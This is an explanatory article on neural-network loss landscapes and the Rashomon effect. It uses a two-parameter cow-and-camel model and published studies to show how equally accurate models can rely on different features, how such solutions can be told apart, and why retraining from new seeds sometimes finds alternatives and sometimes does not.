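# Multiple minima in the loss landscape as different explanations of the same training data

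## The loss landscape and data that can be fitted in more than one way

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training error plotted as a height over every possible setting of its adjustable numbers. Low points are settings that fit the training data well. The same data can often be fitted well in more than one way, and two networks with equally low error can rely on different properties of the input. For example, one classifier of animal photographs may use the animal's shape, while another uses the field or desert behind it. A common and partly correct picture places such networks in separate low-loss regions, each with its own way of solving the task, and suggests that someone who has found one region can search for the next. A model with only two adjustable numbers can show where this picture is accurate and where it is misleading.

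### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "cow". Its behaviour depends on a list of numbers *w*, the parameters or weights, of which a large network has millions or billions. The loss measures how far the outputs fall from the correct labels. For *n* training examples it is usually an average, in the form that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LossLens*, give in their account of a tool for drawing loss landscapes:

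L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w)

The term ℓ is the error on one example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, for instance the squared difference between output and label.

Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

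The learning rate η sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and in practice each step uses only a small batch of the examples. A local minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss, and a global minimum is a point with the lowest loss anywhere. The loss landscapes of neural networks are not shaped like a single bowl, where every starting point would lead to the same lowest level. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many of them contain infinitely many minima.

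Drawings of loss landscapes tend to show minima as isolated pits. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* that these drawings project a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters onto one or two dimensions. Two pits separated by a ridge in a drawing may be connected by a route through a dimension that the drawing leaves out.

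### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians discussed different but equally good models well before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. Breiman's main example is a linear regression that may use only five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations typically fit within one percent of the best. No variable appears in all three of the essay's sample equations, and only one appears in two, so a reader would draw a different list of important variables from each equation.

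Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error, "each of which gave a different picture". Breiman gives this anecdote in two sentences and doesn't say when two minima count as distinct. That matters because many minima of a network differ only in how its units are numbered.

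If many different models fit the data equally well, we cannot tell from the fit which one generated the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) treats this as central to Breiman's argument.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the collection of good models a formal definition, the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

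F is the class of models under consideration, f* is the member of F with the lowest training loss, and ε is a small tolerance. The members of the set are functions, so two parameter settings that compute the same function count once. The set can have separate pieces, with models from different local minima. Researchers use the term underspecification when the training data and training procedure do not determine which of several equally accurate models will result.

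### Two features that always agree

Suppose a classifier receives only two features of each photograph. The feature *s* is the shape of the animal, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The feature *t* is the background, +1 for pasture and −1 for desert. In the training photographs every cow stands in a pasture and every camel in a desert, so both features always equal the label *y*. The model is a weighted sum:

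f = w₁s + w₂t

For a cow the output is w₁ + w₂ and the label is 1. For a camel both change sign, and the squared error is the same. The loss is therefore

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)²

The setting (1, 0) uses shape alone, and (0, 1) uses background alone. Both have zero loss, as does every other pair that adds up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2). The landscape is a straight valley with its floor along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Here, a model's "explanation" of the data means the rule by which it gets the training labels right, together with the features it uses. The shape and background explanations both lie on the valley floor, so the weights can change gradually from one to the other while the loss stays at zero.

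The shape model, the background model and the even mixture have the same training loss, but they are different explanations of the data. For a cow on sand, with s = +1 and t = −1, the output is w₁ − w₂. The shape model gives +1, the background model −1 and the even mixture 0. The true label is +1, so the squared errors are 0, 4 and 1 respectively. Background is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter later. This difference between the features cannot be detected from the training loss.

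The standard way to describe the valley's curvature is with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. In this example all four entries of the matrix equal 2, so the eigenvalue is 4 along (1, 1), straight across the valley, and 0 along (1, −1), the direction of the valley floor. A direction with an eigenvalue at or near zero is called flat. Moving along the flat direction in this example trades reliance on shape for reliance on background.

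Gradient descent does not move along the line of minima w₁ + w₂ = 1. The slope of the loss is −2(1 − w₁ − w₂) for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5). Training ends at (1, 0) only if w₁ exceeded w₂ by exactly 1 at the start.

A single labelled photograph of a cow on sand would add the equation w₁ − w₂ = 1, leaving (1, 0) as the only point with zero loss. The loss landscape depends on the training data, so more data can remove explanations from it. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) show this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They trained one network on all the images, one on 10% of them and one on 1%. All three networks look like minima in two-dimensional slices of the landscape for the 1% subset, but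 only the network trained on all the images looks like one in the landscape for the full collection.

### A valley that bends

A small change to the model bends the valley. Let

f = u₁²s + u₂²t, with loss L = (1 − u₁² − u₂²)²

The parameters are now u₁ and u₂, and each feature's weight is the square of its parameter. The zero-loss set is a circle of radius 1. The point (1, 0) is still the pure shape model and (0, 1) the pure background model, but the straight line between them leaves the circle. At its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), each feature has a weight of 0.25, and the loss is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. This rise above the loss at the two ends is called a barrier. The quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has no barrier because the loss is zero all along it.

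Whether the two solutions are separated thus depends on which paths one allows. If a basin is a low-loss region within which straight lines between solutions meet no barrier, the two solutions lie in different basins even though they share a low-loss region. They are the same two functions as in the first model, where no barrier of any kind separated them, so the barrier here comes from the way the parameters encode the weights.

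The circle also passes through (−1, 0), which computes the same function as (1, 0) because squaring removes the sign. The straight line between these points runs through the origin, where the output is always zero and the loss is 1. The barrier between these two copies of one function is therefore four times as high as the one between two different explanations, so barrier height is a poor measure of how much two solutions differ.

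At every point of the circle, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 8 along the radius and an eigenvalue of 0 along the tangent. The loss stays close to zero along the tangent only for short distances. Moving a distance d from (1, 0) along the tangent raises the loss to d⁴, which is 0.0001 at d = 0.1 and 1 at d = 1. To follow the circle, one has to take short steps and recompute the flat direction after each.

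The encoding also changes where training ends. In the first model, gradient descent keeps the difference between the two weights fixed. In the second, each step multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. Suppose both models train on the same data with the same loss and start from the same function, with a weight of 0.01 on shape and 0.04 on background. The first model ends with 0.485 on shape and 0.515 on background, nearly an even mixture, while the second ends with 0.2 on shape and 0.8 on background.

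### Minima that no path connects

In both versions so far, some path of zero loss joins the two explanations. Truly separate minima need a further ingredient, and a penalty on the weights can supply it. Add one to the first model:

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(√|w₁| + √|w₂|)

Along the old valley floor, the sum of the square roots is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but about 1.41 at the even mixture, so using one feature now has a lower penalty than using two. With λ = 0.1, the two good minima are near (0.975, 0) and (0, 0.975), each with a total loss of about 0.099. Any path between them has to cross the diagonal w₁ = w₂, where the total loss is never below 0.140, so the loss must rise by at least 0.04 along the way. This landscape matches the common picture, in which each explanation has its own low-loss region and the regions are separated by higher loss.

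It has a third minimum at the origin, where the model uses neither feature and the loss is 1. The square root rises so steeply near zero that a very small weight adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. A separate minimum can therefore be simply a failure to fit the data. Larger models have such failures too. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out the local minima of an idealised two-layer network exactly. The minima fall into discrete families, and some are inferior solutions where training can end. Adding units makes the global minima easier to reach.

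Whether a penalty on the weights favors one solution depends on its form. Weight decay, the most common penalty, adds up the squares of the weights. That sum is 1 at the two pure models, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.5 at the even mixture, so weight decay on w₁ and w₂ leaves a single minimum, where the model uses both features equally. The sum of absolute values is 1 everywhere between the two pure models, so penalizing it leaves that stretch of the valley flat.

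Hardly anyone trains networks with a square-root penalty, but Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) proved in *Deep Weight Factorization* that one can arise indirectly. If every weight is replaced by a product of D factors, and ordinary weight decay is applied to the factors, the resulting minima correspond exactly to those of the original model with a penalty of |w| to the power 2/D. Four factors give the square root, while two give only the absolute value. Kolb and colleagues deliberately built these products into networks to drive many weights to zero. Their theorem shows that multiplied parameters and weight decay can together separate explanations, but not how often this happens in networks of the usual design.

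### Why large networks have surfaces of minima

One should expect a connected valley of solutions not just in this small example but in any overparameterised network, meaning one with more parameters than training examples. Cooper (2018) gives the argument in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. Fitting one example perfectly means satisfying one equation in the parameters, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the space of possible settings. With *n* parameters and *d* examples, the perfect fits, if there are any, therefore form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. A network with a million parameters, a single output and 60,000 examples would have a zero-loss surface of 940,000 dimensions. At a typical point on such a surface, the Hessian has *d* positive eigenvalues and n − d eigenvalues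 equal to zero. In the cow and camel model, the cows and camels impose the same equation on two parameters, which leaves one dimension and one flat direction.

The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input. The popular ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, is not smooth because it has a corner at zero. Cooper's proof that perfect fits exist also requires the last hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples, far more than most networks have. Knowing the surface's dimension is not enough to tell whether it is in one piece, although experiments have found curves of low loss connecting independently trained networks.

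The outputs on the training examples stay fixed along the surface, but outputs on other inputs may change, as they do along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Much of the surface comes from directions in which the output doesn't change on any input.

### Different parameters, same function

The hidden units of a network, those between input and output, have no natural order. A network with one hidden layer computes

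f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(vⱼ · x)

in which unit *j* has incoming weights vⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ, and σ is the activation function. Exchange all the weights of unit 1 with those of unit 2, and two terms of the sum trade places. The list of parameters is different and the function is the same. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of ten different units has 10! orderings, so every solution has more than 3.6 million copies scattered over the landscape.

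Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue several such symmetries, including permutation, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged. The same is true for any other positive factor, so each solution lies in a continuous valley of equivalent solutions, whereas permutation produces separate copies.

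Whether the copies are separate or connected depends on the width of the network. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, considered networks with a smooth activation function and only as many units as a perfect fit requires, where that fit is unique apart from reordering the units. With one hidden layer of four units, there are 4! = 24 isolated minima. Adding one unit per layer connects them all. Suppose the added unit has an outgoing weight of zero. Its incoming weights then have no effect on the output, so we can change them to match those of unit 1. The two units now compute the same thing, so we can gradually shift unit 1's outgoing weight to the added unit while keeping the sum constant. Unit 1 then has an outgoing weight of zero, and we can repeat the process with it as the extra unit. Repeating these steps can produce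 any ordering while the loss stays at zero.

Every point on these paths computes the same function. Şimşek and colleagues show that the connected set contains all the perfect fits if the training data cover the whole input space. Photographs in which shape and background always agree don't meet this condition. So twenty-four isolated minima can all represent the same explanation, while the cow and camel model has infinitely many explanations in a single trench.

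Very small networks can fit the same data with different functions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks of two ReLU units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starts produced six distinct networks, which fall into two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions. Theiss and colleagues also show larger networks that compute exactly the same function even though their hidden-unit activity is nearly uncorrelated from one network to another, so a difference in hidden activity does not establish that two networks compute different functions.

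### What a search would have to settle

Someone who has one good model and wants the others faces three questions that the landscape picture raises and cannot answer by itself.

Neither the distance between solutions' parameters nor the number of solutions is enough to tell whether the solutions explain the data differently. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on several data sets and found that networks in a larger near-optimal set did not necessarily disagree more, either in their predictions or in the features behind them.

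Whether the minima are separated can depend on the encoding of the weights, the penalty, the width of the network and the kind of path one tries.

Training may not reach a minimum even if it exists in the loss landscape. Fan and colleagues found that training on 1% of MNIST never produced the better minima in its landscape, which they attribute to the small volume those minima occupy. Because repeating the same training may return to the same large region, some researchers use iterated search, in which they train models one after another and make each differ from those already found.

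## Deciding whether two solutions use different explanations

An iterated search must test whether each new model uses a different explanation from the earlier ones. The distance between their parameters is easy to compute but does not work as a test, because two models with the same explanation can be farther apart than two with different explanations. In the curved version of the cow and camel model, the two copies of the shape model, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are 2 apart, while the shape and background models are only about 1.41 apart. In a ReLU network, rescaling the units can make the distance arbitrarily large without changing any output.

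Researchers compare the models' outputs on unfamiliar inputs, how sensitive those outputs are to each part of the input, the activity of the hidden units, and the effect of changing one feature at a time.

### Disagreement on shifted inputs

The simplest comparison is to run both models on the same inputs and count how often they predict different classes. For a set of models, Apicella and colleagues use ambiguity, the fraction of inputs on which at least two of the models disagree. For the shape model (1, 0) and the background model (0, 1), ambiguity is 0 on the training photographs and 1 on photographs in which *s* and *t* differ. If 5% of the animals in a test set stand on the other animal's usual ground, ambiguity on that set is 0.05.

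The choice of inputs therefore matters most. The inputs need no labels, because the models are compared only with each other, but they must include cases where the competing features indicate different classes. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, show how uninformative a bad sample can be. They trained ten small image classifiers under each of several training settings, such as different learning rates, and measured how widely the ten models' predictions spread. On the 1,000 images with the least spread, the spread had no correlation across training settings with the spread on the full data set.

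Counting how often two models predict different classes also discards information. The models (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) use the two features in similar proportions, but their outputs for a cow on sand are 0.2 and −0.2, so they predict different classes for every shifted photograph. The pure shape model and (0.6, 0.4) output 1 and 0.2, so they predict the same class, although only the second uses the background. Comparing the numerical outputs ranks the pairs correctly, because the gap is 0.4 for the similar pair and 0.8 for the other. Neither version of the measure identifies the feature behind a disagreement.

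### Input gradients

The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input feature. For the weighted sum, it is (w₁, w₂) at every input, which gives (1, 0) for the shape model and (0, 1) for the background model. These gradients are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). This holds even on the training photographs, because the derivative describes how the output would change if one feature changed slightly and the other stayed fixed. Input gradients are therefore useful when no shifted data, such as photographs of cows on sand, is available.

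Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They compared each model's most important features, scored with SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the input. On a set of home-equity credit records with 23 features, two models shared on average 65% of their top five features with the same sign. All five matched in 6% of cases, compared with 57% on a data set with ten features. With DeepSHAP, another scoring method, all five matched in 18% of cases on the home-equity data and 39% on the ten-feature data, so the amount of divergence depends on the scoring method as well as on the models.

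The gradient with respect to a feature can be small even when the output depends heavily on that feature. If the output is tanh(5*s*), the gradient at *s* = 1 is about 0.001 because the curve is almost flat there, but changing *s* to −1 changes the output by about 2. Gradients can also differ between two networks that recognise digits in the same way. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weights never affect the loss, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values. Networks trained from different seeds will then have different gradients at that pixel.

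Importance scores can also make two classifiers look different when their probabilities are identical. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that adding the same function of the input to both logits of a two-class model leaves every probability unchanged but can change the importance scores computed from one logit. Differentiating the logit gap with respect to the input avoids this problem.

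Explanation methods that rely on random sampling add their own noise. SHAP credits each feature with its average effect across combinations of the other features, and often estimates that average from a sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately. On two smaller data sets the model's seed generally caused more disagreement, but on two larger ones the explainer's seed did. It therefore helps to run such a method twice on the same model before comparing two models.

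### Internal representations and CKA

A representation is the activity of a layer's hidden units in response to a set of inputs. Comparing it unit by unit makes little sense, since the units have no natural order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let X be a table of activity with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, and Y the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's mean, the matrix XXᵀ holds the similarity between every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ does so for the second. Linear CKA measures how well these two matrices align:

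CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Reordering or rotating the units, or multiplying all activity by a common factor, leaves it unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity because a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish representations once a layer has as many units as there are inputs.

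CKA needs no labels, but to tell the shape model from the background model it needs inputs in which animal and ground vary separately. Suppose the shape model has one hidden unit carrying *s* and the background model has one carrying *t*. On the training photographs, the two units have identical activations, so CKA is 1. On a balanced set of all four combinations of animal and ground, the activations are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0.

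Even on the balanced set, CKA can be high for networks that use different explanations and low for networks that use the same one. If two networks both carry (s, t) in their hidden layers, but one reads out only *s* and the other only *t*, their CKA is 1 even though their explanations differ. A network that carries (s, 10t) but gives the second unit an outgoing weight of zero outputs *s* for every input, as the one-unit shape model does, yet the CKA between the two is 0.01.

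CKA can also change in trained networks with little change in accuracy. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues retrained an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy to raise or lower the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs. Accuracy was 85.5% after they maximised CKA between all layers and 85.4% after they minimised it. They also compared a normally trained network, one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one, and found fairly high CKA between their early layers. Other measures have not solved the problem. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), none consistently beat the others in tests of how well they track differences in behaviour.

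### Changing one feature at a time

To test a model by intervention, we can change one feature of an input, keep the others fixed and measure the change in output. In the shape model, replacing a cow with a camel on the same pasture changes the output by 2, and replacing the pasture with desert changes it by 0. In the background model these effects are reversed, and in the even mixture both are 1. The test therefore shows which features each model uses, as well as whether the models differ. Because it uses changes of realistic size, it also detects the dependence that the gradient of tanh(5s) misses. Under one formal definition, two models are mechanistically similar if their outputs are unaffected by the same interventions.

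Importance scores may not be enough to decide whether two models use different explanations. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models on driving scenes to predict a car's action and used them to find the object that caused it. They ranked the features behind each choice and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W averaged 0.32 among 100 tree-based models and only 0.07 among 32 graph neural networks of similar accuracy. The researchers could not determine whether the models had found equally valid reasons, such as a pedestrian and a ball that both justify braking, or had picked up spurious features. They suggest intervening by removing the objects that earlier models treated as relevant.

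The test requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature. These are easy to make in a simulation but hard to make from photographs, where editing may leave traces that affect a model's output. An easier substitute is occlusion, which Apicella and colleagues include among their methods. It involves covering part of the image and recording the change in output. But the covered patch rarely matches a single feature, and an image with a missing patch is unusual.

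Interventions can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to change. They can also miss two features when either one is enough to produce the same output. If a model outputs the larger of *s* and *t*, changing only one of them has no effect on the output for a cow in a pasture. Changing either one does affect the output for a camel in a desert, so the test should start from examples of every class.

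### Equal outputs with different representations

Two models can have nearly identical outputs but very different internal representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the last hidden layer of a broad family of classifiers and language models. If two models produce exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the layer's dimensions, then an invertible linear transformation turns one representation into the other. Nearly equal probabilities give no similar guarantee. In one constructed series of model pairs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the best-matched directions of the two representations stayed at 0.001 or below. This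 can happen because labels with tiny probabilities hardly affect the divergence but still help determine where the layer places each input.

Their trained example is less extreme. Two image classifiers had almost the same test loss, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The divergence between the two classifiers' outputs was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close despite the similar loss.

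Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of solutions for a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity from *h* to Q*h* but leaves the output the same. Braun and colleagues could therefore arrange the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network computed. Changing W₂ alone gives a new function with the same representation.

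The training data determine how similar the hidden layer's representations of any two inputs are if the solution has the smallest possible sum of squared weights, or if it is one of those that best withstand random noise in the weights. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not constrain the representations in this way. The analysis covers all solutions, whether or not training would reach them, so it does not show that ordinary training produces the less constrained solutions. Training that favours small weights may well produce more comparable representations.

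Braun and colleagues also reshaped the hidden activity of a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They made its activity on 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image. The predictions on other images may have changed, but some changes to a representation, such as adding a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero, preserve the output on every input. Such a unit is a counterexample to a claim by Heljakka and colleagues that any difference in representation implies a difference in predictions on some input.

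### Whether a changed representation is a changed explanation

If an altered network computes the same function as the original on every input, it does not have a new explanation. Every intervention on the input has the same effect in both networks, so they rely on the same features in the same way. The difference between them may still matter to someone who is studying how the network computes its answer or is worried about noise in the weights, but it doesn't help someone who wants a model that uses shape instead of background. The same applies to vision transformers, a type of image network, whose representations researchers have also changed without changing the function.

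Nobody can check every input in practice, so a difference in representation may be a sign of a difference in behaviour that the available inputs do not expose. Heljakka and colleagues found some support for this using SVCCA, which correlates the main directions of activity in two layers. Across training settings, differences in representation on the 1,000 images where predictions varied least were correlated with the prediction spread on the full data set. They found no correlation with prediction spread when they used CKA instead. A low CKA is therefore a reason to test the outputs further, but it is not by itself evidence of a new explanation.

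### Testing a supposed alternative

The first test is to compare the two solutions' numerical outputs on inputs where the candidate features predict different labels, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. To judge whether a difference is large, one can compare it with how much the original model's outputs change after a little more training with the data in a new order.

If the two models differ by clearly more than that, changing one feature at a time can show which one is responsible. If the models respond equally to each feature and their difference is spread over many ambiguous images, that suggests noise near the boundary between classes.

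If the two solutions give the same outputs on shifted inputs, or no shifted inputs are available, their input gradients can be compared on the training data. Where the gradients differ, the next step is to make a realistic change to the input in the direction of the difference and compare the outputs again. If no realistic change makes the outputs differ, the gradient difference does not count as a difference in explanation.

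The second model is the same solution as the original if its outputs on the shifted inputs differ from the original's by no more than the original's own drift, and each single-feature change has the same effect in both models. This holds even if their weights are far apart and their CKA is low. The conclusion covers only the features tested, unless reordering and rescaling the hidden units turns one network's weights exactly into the other's, in which case the two functions are identical on every input.

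## Retraining from new random seeds, and why one solution keeps coming back

The easiest way to look for a solution with a different explanation is to train the same network again with a new random seed. The seed is a number that determines every random choice in training, including the initial weights, the order of the examples and, in networks with dropout, which hidden units are switched off at each step. Each attempt takes one ordinary training run and doesn't require knowing in advance which features compete. New seeds lead to clearly different explanations on some tasks, but on others every seed leads to the same one.

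### Tasks on which seeds diverge

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On new MNLI pairs, every model got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

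The models differed far more on HANS, a test set that includes sentence pairs whose word overlap suggests the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. A model that treats shared words as implication would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. Most models therefore relied heavily on word overlap, some took more account of word order, and none learned a dependable rule of grammar. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the models that do better on HANS's overlap cases also lie in a separate basin from those that do worse.

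Some of the spread between seeds on any test is noise, because a test set is a sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a small data set. The standard deviation of the smaller model's error between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on the whole data distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread was real. Noise can't explain the HANS result either, where the standard deviation on the swapped sentences was 17 points. Even a test with only 100 examples would add just 4 points of noise.

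D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar divergence in vision, medicine and language. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, each from a different random seed. Accuracy on the unaltered test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the unaltered images hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

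Their figures for disagreement are weaker evidence. Two of the models gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet test images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. But accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9%, and models that make more mistakes can disagree more often. The ratio of disagreement to error was 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet, so lower accuracy can account for most of the rise in disagreement.

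D'Amour and colleagues came closer to identifying the feature responsible in one of their language experiments. They fine-tuned BERT models to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, then changed only the pronoun's gender and measured how much the probability of choosing a given occupation changed. Across 100 models with different random seeds, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between these changes and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The seed therefore affected how much a model relied on gender stereotypes but had almost no effect on its accuracy.

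Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can also learn different procedures for the same task. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 of them to reproduce a time interval. Each network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal delay. They reduced each network's activity to a small graph of its states and transitions, and found only a few different graphs among the 400. In some networks, the activity follows the same path during both intervals. If the second pulse comes too late, these networks produce their output pulse without waiting for it. Other networks follow separate paths and do not make this error. The difference did not appear in training because the training intervals were too short.

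Turner and colleagues also trained 10,000 networks, each with two units and four weights, to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some networks settled near the target, some circled near it, and others passed through it and then decayed towards zero. The solution set included a continuous surface and isolated islands. The initial weights determined which kind of solution a network reached.

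### Which random choices matter

When networks are trained from scratch and only some of the random choices can be varied, the initial weights are a sensible place to start. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, the order of the examples or the dropout pattern within each pool. On their three tabular data sets, new initial weights generally gave the widest range of accuracy. For recordings of spoken letters, for instance, the standard deviation of accuracy at the smallest batch size was 1.6 points with new initial weights, 1.2 with a new data order and 0.9 with new dropout patterns.

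The wider range left fewer models close to the best one, but those models often disagreed more in their predictions and, on the tabular data, shared fewer important features. The three sources differed less on the two image data sets.

Fine-tuning starts with most of the weights already set by pretraining, so a new seed changes much less of the starting point than it does in training from scratch. The 100 BERT models in the MNLI experiment shared all their pretrained weights and still behaved differently. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining too would produce more variety. D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it. They fine-tuned five separately pretrained models with 20 seeds each, which gave them 100 pronoun models, and found that both stages affected how much the models relied on gender. Repeating only the fine-tuning may therefore miss solutions that are easier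 to reach from another pretrained model.

### Tasks on which every seed finds the same solution

The 100 BERT models still had some errors in common. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no model scored above 4% on HANS pairs of this type. Results on these passive sentences were nearly identical across seeds, even though results on sentences with swapped subjects and objects varied widely.

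Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets to study this kind of repetition in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to rely on the features that are easiest to learn. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, a threshold with one class on each side. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

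In one data set, a linear feature and 49 independent 5-slab features each determined the label perfectly. To test which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled feature values between examples, which removes their relation to the label, and measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is none). Shuffling the linear feature reduced this measure to 0.5, while shuffling all the 5-slab features left it at 1.0, so the networks did not use the 5-slab features. The result was the same for several architectures, and in related tests it did not change with the optimiser, the activation function, dropout or the size of the initial weights.

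The same pattern appeared with images. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a car or truck below, and either part indicated the class. Four large image classifiers used only the digit. They could have learned to use the photographs, since one of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

Networks used the simple feature even when more complex features were more accurate. In another data set, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the more complex features allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes all relied on the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

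When Shah and colleagues made all the features equally complex, different seeds led to networks that used different features. Averaging the predictions of ten such networks raised accuracy by about 20 points. When one noisy feature was simpler than the rest, the networks from every seed used that feature and made the same mistakes, so averaging did not help. Retraining from new seeds can therefore find different solutions when several features are about equally easy to learn, but may fail to find any when one is much easier.

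These data sets exaggerate the contrast between simple and complex features. Natural features are harder to define and rank, although *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the bias without relying on such artificial data. The network's design matters too. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained six types of network on data that two grammar rules fitted equally well. Some types arrived at the same rule in nearly every run, while others varied between runs. On a toy data set of colours, discussed below, every restart found the same rule.

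Retraining many times sometimes finds a rare solution. In another study that McCoy and colleagues cite, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a small number succeeded. Training that many was feasible because the networks were small.

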